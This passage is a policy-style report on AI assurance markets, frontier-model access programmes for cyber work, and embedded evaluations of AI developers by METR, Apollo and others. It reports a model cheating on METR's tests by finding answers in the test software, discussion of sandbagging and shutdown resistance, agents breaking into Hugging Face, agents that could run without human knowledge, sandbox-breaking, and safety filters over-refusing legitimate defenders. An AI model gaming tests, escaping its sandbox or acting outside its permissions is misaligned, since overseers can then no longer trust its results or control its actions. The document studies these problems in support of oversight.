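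Buyers do not yet seem to want repeated checks. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that, according to assessors at a 2026 workshop in Glasgow, customers requested monitoring after release less than any other service. A hospital that asks for a certificate only when it signs the contract gives the vendor little reason to pay for a second one.

### The size of the British market

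Frontier Economics, a consultancy commissioned by DSIT, estimated that Britain's 524 AI assurance suppliers produced £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services used up in producing it. The suppliers employed about 12,600 people.

The 524 firms consist of 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 33 companies that use AI and assess it in-house, and 84 specialists. The specialists, most of them small, contributed about £0.36 billion. DSIT compares these 84 with the 17 specialists that an earlier government study found in 2023, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

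Britain therefore already has some market for AI assurance. DSIT sorts its products into two groups: advice, training and procedures for companies that want to manage their own AI, and technical tools for assessing systems. A company can benefit from either even if no other company buys them. But in 2024 Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. The cold-start model would predict this pattern, since a certificate is worth little until outsiders recognise it. However, one would expect the same pattern in any young industry, so it does not prove that the model is right.

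The two official projections for 2035 are £6.53 billion, in DSIT's 2024 study, and £18.8 billion, in the 2025 roadmap. Reaching them from £1.01 billion in 2024 requires annual growth of about 18% and 30% respectively.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that the lower figure assumes the growth of the previous five years will continue and many of the present barriers will remain. The higher figure depends on removing the barriers to widespread use of AI itself, since more AI would mean more to assess. The roadmap does not explain how it arrived at the number. Its foreword presents the figure as a minimum ("over £18.8 billion"), while the ministerial statement of the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), presents it as a maximum ("as much as").

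The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion that year. To reach £18.8 billion, assurance alone would have to grow to more than one and a half times that size. That is possible in a sector that doubled in a year, but that figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

Frontier Economics also concludes that supply and demand are both below their potential, for four reasons: coordination failure (which includes the cold-start problem), information asymmetry, uncertainty about the AI market, and benefits to people outside the contract. Bringing vendors and hospitals together would not solve the last of these, so the audit of safeguards against criminal misuse would still go unsold.

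### Why customers hold back

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, studied demand for AI assurance in 2026. Its paper, *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, finds that customers buy less independent assurance than its value would justify, and attributes existing demand to regulation, liability or market expectations.

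Pratt, who works at PAI, lists four reasons for the weak demand. Regulators have not said clearly what they expect. Companies know little about the risks of new systems or about what an assessor could do for them, and they fear exposing their proprietary technology. Wahl, describing the same research, adds that large developers already have their own testing teams, and that many companies are waiting to see which rules they will face. A company that expects a new law may sensibly postpone an audit, since the law might require a different one. The prospect of public design can therefore delay private demand.

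Most of these reasons have little to do with waiting for the other side of the market. A hospital that has never heard of AI audits would not buy one even if every vendor offered it. DSIT found a similar lack of awareness among British companies. Only 35% of survey respondents were familiar with red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT also found that most customers bought assurance to protect their reputation. That motive gives them more reason to choose a recognisable badge than a careful test, and may do little to address risks that the public has not noticed.

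At the Glasgow workshop, which PAI co-hosted, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When asked what would help most, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Many people who attend an assurance workshop sell or promote assurance, so it is unsurprising that they support laws that would bring them customers. Still, their answers show that many people close to the trade do not expect it to grow fast enough without help. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful, and notes that earlier work identified market forces as a possible strong incentive for growth.

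A temporary subsidy would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the two sides are only waiting for each other, the market should continue after the subsidy ends. If customers value an audit at less than it costs, they will stop buying audits once they have to pay the full price.

### Private ways out

The most direct remedy in the example is for a large buyer to require assurance, and British defence has come close to trying this. The Ministry of Defence is a dominant customer for military AI in Britain and has a policy, JSP 936, on making such systems dependable. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by Imperial College London, draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Interviewees said the policy had usefully focused discussions about assurance but needed more detail.

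The policy has not yet produced a thriving market for outside assurance. Senior officers help each part of the ministry to develop its own approach, so suppliers may see the ministry more as many small customers than as one large one. Units can also do some of the work in-house. Suppliers told Karner and colleagues that contracts were short and that pilots might not lead to further work, which makes it risky to build a service for the ministry. Without certification, officials struggle to tell good assessors from bad ones and often adapt their internal procedures instead. A requirement to assure AI helps the market much less than a requirement to obtain a particular outside certificate.

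A large buyer can also fail to start a market because it has the skills to do the work itself. Britain's intelligence agencies were the customers best placed to start a market for AI assurance, but they adopted AI early, when there were few outside assessors, and checked it themselves. Outside firms have since appeared, but the agencies still do most of the work in-house and buy only specialised tools. The police, who had fewer skills of their own, hired the National Physical Laboratory, a public body, to test live facial recognition, and it subcontracted to a private company.

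Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these patterns are, and secrecy makes defence an unusual case. But something similar may be happening among private buyers. *The Missing Layer*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, describes advanced users of AI who each build their own system of checks largely from scratch. Regulators, insurers and the public have no common way to recognise the results. If these companies agreed on one certificate, they might together reach the share of demand that none has alone. The New York Stock Exchange did something like this for company audits.

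Subsidy has a longer record. Fire insurers subsidized Underwriters Laboratories, and philanthropists now support several AI evaluators. The British government's Fairness Innovation Challenge gave more than £500,000 to four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias. It ended in March 2025 and the methods are public, but it is unclear from the government's roadmap whether anyone has since paid to use them. The money went to suppliers, although subsidizing buyers was cheaper in the example. In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired assessors with companies deploying generative AI. Pairing gives both sides experience, but if the group is small, its members may leave as the 10% did.

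A third way is to sell something that one side wants even if the other never joins. If a $200,000 audit finds faults that would have cost the vendor $220,000 to fix after release, the vendor gains $20,000 even if no hospital asks for the audit. Moody's ratings worked the same way, since investors benefited from them without the other side joining. This approach has had the most visible success in AI, since much of the British market consists of advice and tools that are useful to a company on its own.

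It is less clear whether such services will grow into a market for certificates. A vendor that buys tests to find its own faults has no duty to publish the results and may prefer not to. Resaro adds that tests designed for one customer are expensive and hard to compare with other customers' tests. An assessor could have hundreds of satisfied clients without giving a hospital any way to choose between them. A certificate market may be most likely to develop if assessors use the same tests for every client from the start, because vendors that do well would then have comparable results to advertise.

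Finally, an assessor can sell the certificate together with insurance, as Hartford did with boilers and the American startup AIUC now does with AI agents. Hospitals then have less need to study the audit, because the insurer has promised to pay for certain losses. If this reduced the cost of asking from $5,000 to $1,000, hospitals would start asking once 5% of vendors were certified, instead of 25%. The 10% of vendors who failed to start the market earlier would now succeed if they kept their certificates long enough for hospitals to respond.

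Armilla sells liability cover to companies that deploy AI, and performance warranties for vendors. Wahl hopes for a cycle in which audits make insurance cheaper and cheaper insurance leads to more audits, but gives no figures on how many customers have bought audits for this reason or whether their losses fell. Partnership on AI expects some of this cycle to develop by itself, but warns that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" because it needs many of the things that assurance lacks. A company that sells audits and insurance together also has to cover the first losses without knowing how large they will be, so it needs more capital than a testing laboratory.

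## How customers buy access to frontier models

The vendor of the hospital's AI agent can buy access to a frontier model in an afternoon. It opens an account with the developer and connects its software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It pays by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for its model Claude Fable 5.2, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

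The market for access to frontier models emerged spontaneously. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times what it was a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000. Some customers pay a monthly subscription, but more than four fifths of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

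### Resellers and routing services

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power over the internet ("the cloud"), also sell Anthropic's Claude. Customers buy it through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. This saves customers from taking on a new supplier and gives Anthropic access to three very large sales forces. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts sales through the three companies at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023.

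Reuters estimates that cloud companies kept $351 million of Anthropic's $2.16 billion in sales through them in 2025, or about 16%. Their share may have risen since. Anthropic paid its sales partners $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase equal to more than a third of its cloud sales in those six months. But those partners include other firms, so the cloud companies' share may be lower than that.

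The cloud companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models. Akerlof's concern that private remedies can concentrate power applies here, although a customer who dislikes one cloud company can use another or buy directly from Anthropic.

A routing service, such as OpenRouter, gives customers access to models from many developers through one account. Customers can switch models by changing a name in the request, without a new contract or another bill. The service can charge a fee on what the customer spends or add a margin to the developer's price. Some other products also offer a choice of developers. Amazon's Bedrock carries Claude and models from OpenAI, and Cursor, a tool for writing software, lets programmers choose between several developers' models.

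### Why this market did not stall

A model that drafts clinical notes is useful to its first customer, so one developer can sell to one buyer without either waiting for anyone else. A certificate, by contrast, is worth little to a vendor until hospitals ask for it.

Trying a model is also cheap. Suppose the vendor tests Fable 5.2 on 1,000 recorded consultations, and each takes 3,000 tokens to read and 500 to write up. Reading would cost $24 and writing $20, for a total of $44. A few clinicians could then compare the notes with the recordings, and within days the vendor would know whether the model handles ordinary consultations, though not whether it makes a fatal error once in 100,000 consultations. A wrong choice also costs little, since Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

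Developers had to spend a great deal before they had many customers. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion. Private investors covered such losses. Google has put in about $23 billion and Amazon about $18 billion. Investors took a risk on future demand, but no customer's decision to buy depended on another's.

The intermediaries also had an easy start. In Caillaud and Jullien's model, an intermediary may have to pay one side of the market to join. But the cloud companies already had millions of business accounts, and a routing service could begin as an ordinary customer of each developer.

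### Cyber functions for selected customers

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began choosing which customers could use their models' strongest cyber functions. They did so because a model that finds a security flaw for a program's owner can find the same flaw for a criminal. If a developer sold this ability to anyone who could pay, much of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer and the seller.

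In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, and in June it added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also limited the later Mythos 5.1 to a small set of organisations it had vetted.

The public can buy a restricted model, Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable has additional filters that block requests such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). When a filter blocks a cyber request, an older Claude model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 has the same starting price as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude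 Mythos 5.2*, so a customer cannot get past the filters by paying more.

Filters also stop legitimate work. In August, frontier models were frequently refusing requests from many cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cyber requests than its predecessor, with equally strong safeguards. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

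Customers who need more can apply to Anthropic, which sets out the terms in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
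| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and those who want Red Team Access must also prove their experience. For a small testing firm, the proof includes a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic decides, but it reviews every top-tier application with the US government.

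OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue, and need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI sells its GPT-6 Astra model more widely, but relaxes the model's cyber safeguards only for organisations approved for the upper tier, Daybreak Red. OpenAI tells applicants that a purchase does not guarantee access. It considers their identity, risk, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an applicant meets that last criterion.

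Resellers play a small part in how Anthropic admits customers. A customer who buys Claude through a cloud company links their cloud account to Anthropic's portal and proves that they administer the account. Anthropic then checks the customer's identity or business itself. Software platforms built on Claude send their customers to the same portal. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or sharing it with outsiders, because that would let people bypass its checks.

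Developers can also sell a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and give the user only a list of flaws or a suggested repair. Business customers can use one of these tools, Claude Security, without joining the verification programme. This approach reaches many more defenders, but it depends on users being unable to steer the tool towards other tasks.

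### OpenAI and Cursor

A private company that controls access to a model can also cut off an existing customer. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of the firm that makes Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

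OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains why the company would not provide its future models to Cursor. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that it had a new level of accountability for the use of Astra. It gave Cursor the longest notice the contract provided.

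OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had been suing the company since 2024. Distrust and rivalry would both have led to the same decision, so an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered.

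Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still use the models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud company. Competition therefore limited the damage, but a security firm that needs a capability only one or two developers offer would have fewer alternatives.

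### Should a public body decide who gets access?

A designated gatekeeper would decide who could use dangerous capabilities. It could apply one set of criteria to every developer's models, so a security firm would apply once, and Anthropic and OpenAI could not reach different decisions about it. The gatekeeper could also give reasons and hear appeals. At present, a firm that Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application. Anthropic may also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

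The developers have a conflict of interest too, because they sell security products that compete with those of some firms applying for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The developers also decide what most outside evaluators can test.

Even a developer with no rivals might choose its customers badly, because it does not bear all the consequences. Suppose it would earn $20,000 from an applicant, who would gain another $10,000 from access. The applicant has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the model and causing $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000. If the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, it expects to lose $5,000 and admits the applicant. A gatekeeper that counted everyone's gains and losses would refuse, because the expected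 harm exceeds the combined gain of $30,000.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies may bring in less money than it costs to review their application. Anthropic has partly addressed this by setting aside $35 million in credits for work on securing such software.

One objection to a public gatekeeper is that it could slow access. Anthropic aims to decide on most defenders' applications within two days, but sets no target for the tier it reviews with the government. That tier also covers the most dangerous cases, so the government's involvement may not be the main reason there is no target. Delay still matters, because defenders are trying to repair software before similar models spread. A two-month review would use up a third of a six-month lead.

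Another objection is that a national gatekeeper has no authority over foreign developers or over models that anyone can download, so attackers may obtain similar abilities elsewhere while defenders wait for approval. Private gatekeepers have this problem too, but they can relax their rules quickly when a rival releases a comparable model. Errors would also do more harm under a single gatekeeper, because one false identity could give an attacker access to every developer's models at once.

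Political control is the most serious objection, and it has already disrupted access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

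The order shows how abruptly a government can use such power, even without a designated gatekeeper. Leaving admission to the developers did not protect their customers. A gatekeeper that had to publish its criteria and explain its decisions might have been more predictable than an order under export law, unless the government could overrule the gatekeeper in the same way.

A narrower form of public design would leave admission to the developers and add an independent appeal. Anthropic already relies on outside judgements of testing firms, which can qualify through accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or under CHECK, a British government scheme. Developers could still cut off a dangerous customer at once, and the appeal body would review the decision afterwards. This would keep most of the private system's speed and let rejected firms appeal to someone who does not compete with them.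 An appeal would probably have done little for Cursor, which mainly wanted ordinary models for writing software and whose supplier had a contractual right to leave.

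## How evaluators obtain access to frontier models

An evaluator can open the same kind of account as the hospital's AI vendor and start testing a released model the same day. The evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release or to learn how it was trained. Developers grant this permission through individual contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms.

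### Trading access for credibility

Only the developer has the unreleased model and its training records, so an evaluator who dislikes the terms of access cannot go to another supplier. Granting access is also risky for the developer. AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A bad finding also harms the company that granted access.

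In return for access, the developer gains credibility. Suppose a favourable report from an independent evaluator is worth $20 million to a developer, a damaging one costs it $100 million, and leaks cost it $5 million on average. If the developer sees a 10% chance of a damaging report, it expects to gain $3 million by granting access. At a 20% chance, it expects to lose $9 million, so it refuses. Developers that expect a damaging report therefore have the least reason to grant access.

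If developers can block publication, the damaging report never appears, so the developer with a 20% chance of one now expects to gain $11 million. Readers who know about the veto will trust a favourable report less, but the developer still expects to gain $3 million even if the report is worth half as much. A veto therefore persuades more developers to admit evaluators but makes published reports less informative.

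Trade secrets are easier to manage. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. These methods would reduce the $5 million that the developer expects to lose from leaks, but not the $100 million cost of a damaging report.

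### What evaluators can learn at each degree of access

An evaluator can test a released model through its public interface and usually publish the results without asking anyone. Models that anyone can download are even easier to study. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without involvement from their Chinese developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the developer withheld bad results.

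Evaluators with access to an unreleased model can report a danger while the developer can still delay the release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that some assessors also receive a version with fewer safeguards. By comparing the two versions, they can tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it.

Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by finding the expected answer inside the test software. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded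 that the model could not fully automate AI research, but this judgement relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some assessors receive this raw text and can search it for signs of "sandbagging", in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. METR had the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and saw that the model often reasoned about the test it was taking. METR found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether a model has done so, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

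Training records can show when a behaviour began and whether the training encouraged it. For example, a model may pass a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it to pass. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, argues that only someone with the training data and test logs can detect this.

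An evaluator with access to staff and internal documents can learn whether the company monitors all the AI agents it uses internally, and what it does after a warning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on such procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The problem arose well before the final version of a model existed, so Apollo says tests of final versions could not have caught it. This point about timing is hard to dispute, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself.

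Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the highest level AI auditors had reached by January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

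An AAL-3 auditor would make still fewer assumptions, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues do not think either level is feasible yet, and they call for research and trials. An auditor today may therefore have extensive access and still be unable to prove that the company has hidden nothing.

### From pre-release tests to work inside the company

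METR first tested models in partnership with developers in March 2023, on GPT-4 and Claude. Since then, the usual arrangement has been a short test before release, under a confidentiality agreement. In April 2025, METR said it had been given little time to test two OpenAI models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show that it kept control over what assessors can publish. The excerpts class an unreleased model's outputs, and anything an assessor discovers by using the model, as OpenAI's confidential information. The assessor needs written approval before publishing, and the contract's terms are also confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check the facts.

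METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not interfere with its conclusions about safety, and it says the review did not change them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Meanwhile, METR had begun to see more of what happens inside companies. Anthropic showed it an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) reviewed the report in March. METR says one of its employees also spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

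METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop. An outsider with access only to the public models could hardly have reached that conclusion.

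METR made concessions to get this access. Any company could have left the project without readers knowing, up until it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed all of this itself and stands by its findings.

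After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examine its records on site for six days, spread over three visits. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers.

At about the same time, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to Reuters, OpenAI had them escorted on site and kept the devices they used on its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

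### The September pledges and the dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies as a first step towards slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same and promised "employee-like access".

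Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

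Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property. He denied this and called the explanation a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It says the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their public letter and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the Wall Street Journal's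 sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

OpenAI has not described the breach in public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. METR kept its relationship with OpenAI, and the two signed a new agreement in November. But the dismissals may make staff more cautious. Whether or not OpenAI was justified in dismissing people, an employee who doesn't know which conversation with an evaluator could get them fired has good reason to say less.

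### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

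Anthropic can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can dispute the redactions in public without revealing what they cover. These terms seem to have followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, though one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

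Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

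On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and correct training.

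Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the best-documented access agreement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can use relevant code, training data and records, and can query versions of a model from different stages of training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

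*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish its own conclusions but allow OpenAI to remove confidential evidence that supports them. If Apollo learns something in conversation with an OpenAI employee, it must confirm it independently or obtain a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to give the statement, Apollo may tell readers and explain how this limits its conclusions.

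| Arrangement | Duration | Contact with staff | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four developers | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Not reported | Companies could remove non-public information; METR noted only important removals | No company approval of the public report, but a company could withdraw first |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Some technical staff | By OpenAI, and evaluators could not independently disclose it | Broad summary |
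| METR at Anthropic | Not reported | Staff encouraged to share as with colleagues | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | No approval needed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic's approval needed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Two public reports |
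| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Confidential information | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Approved researchers | Confidential information | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses |

As the table shows, METR could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions in August, but Apollo can now tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic has gone further by giving up its veto over METR and limiting redactions to a few subjects.

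None of the developers has announced which AAL its arrangement would reach. METR's work at Anthropic appears closest to AAL-2, since it covers the company's practices and METR can look up information itself. The Apollo pilot provides detailed records but on a narrower subject, and it lets OpenAI choose more of the evidence.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics soon compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new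 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz also thinks the terms fall short of the promise, but he praises the choice of assessors and prefers the agreements to having none.

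OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

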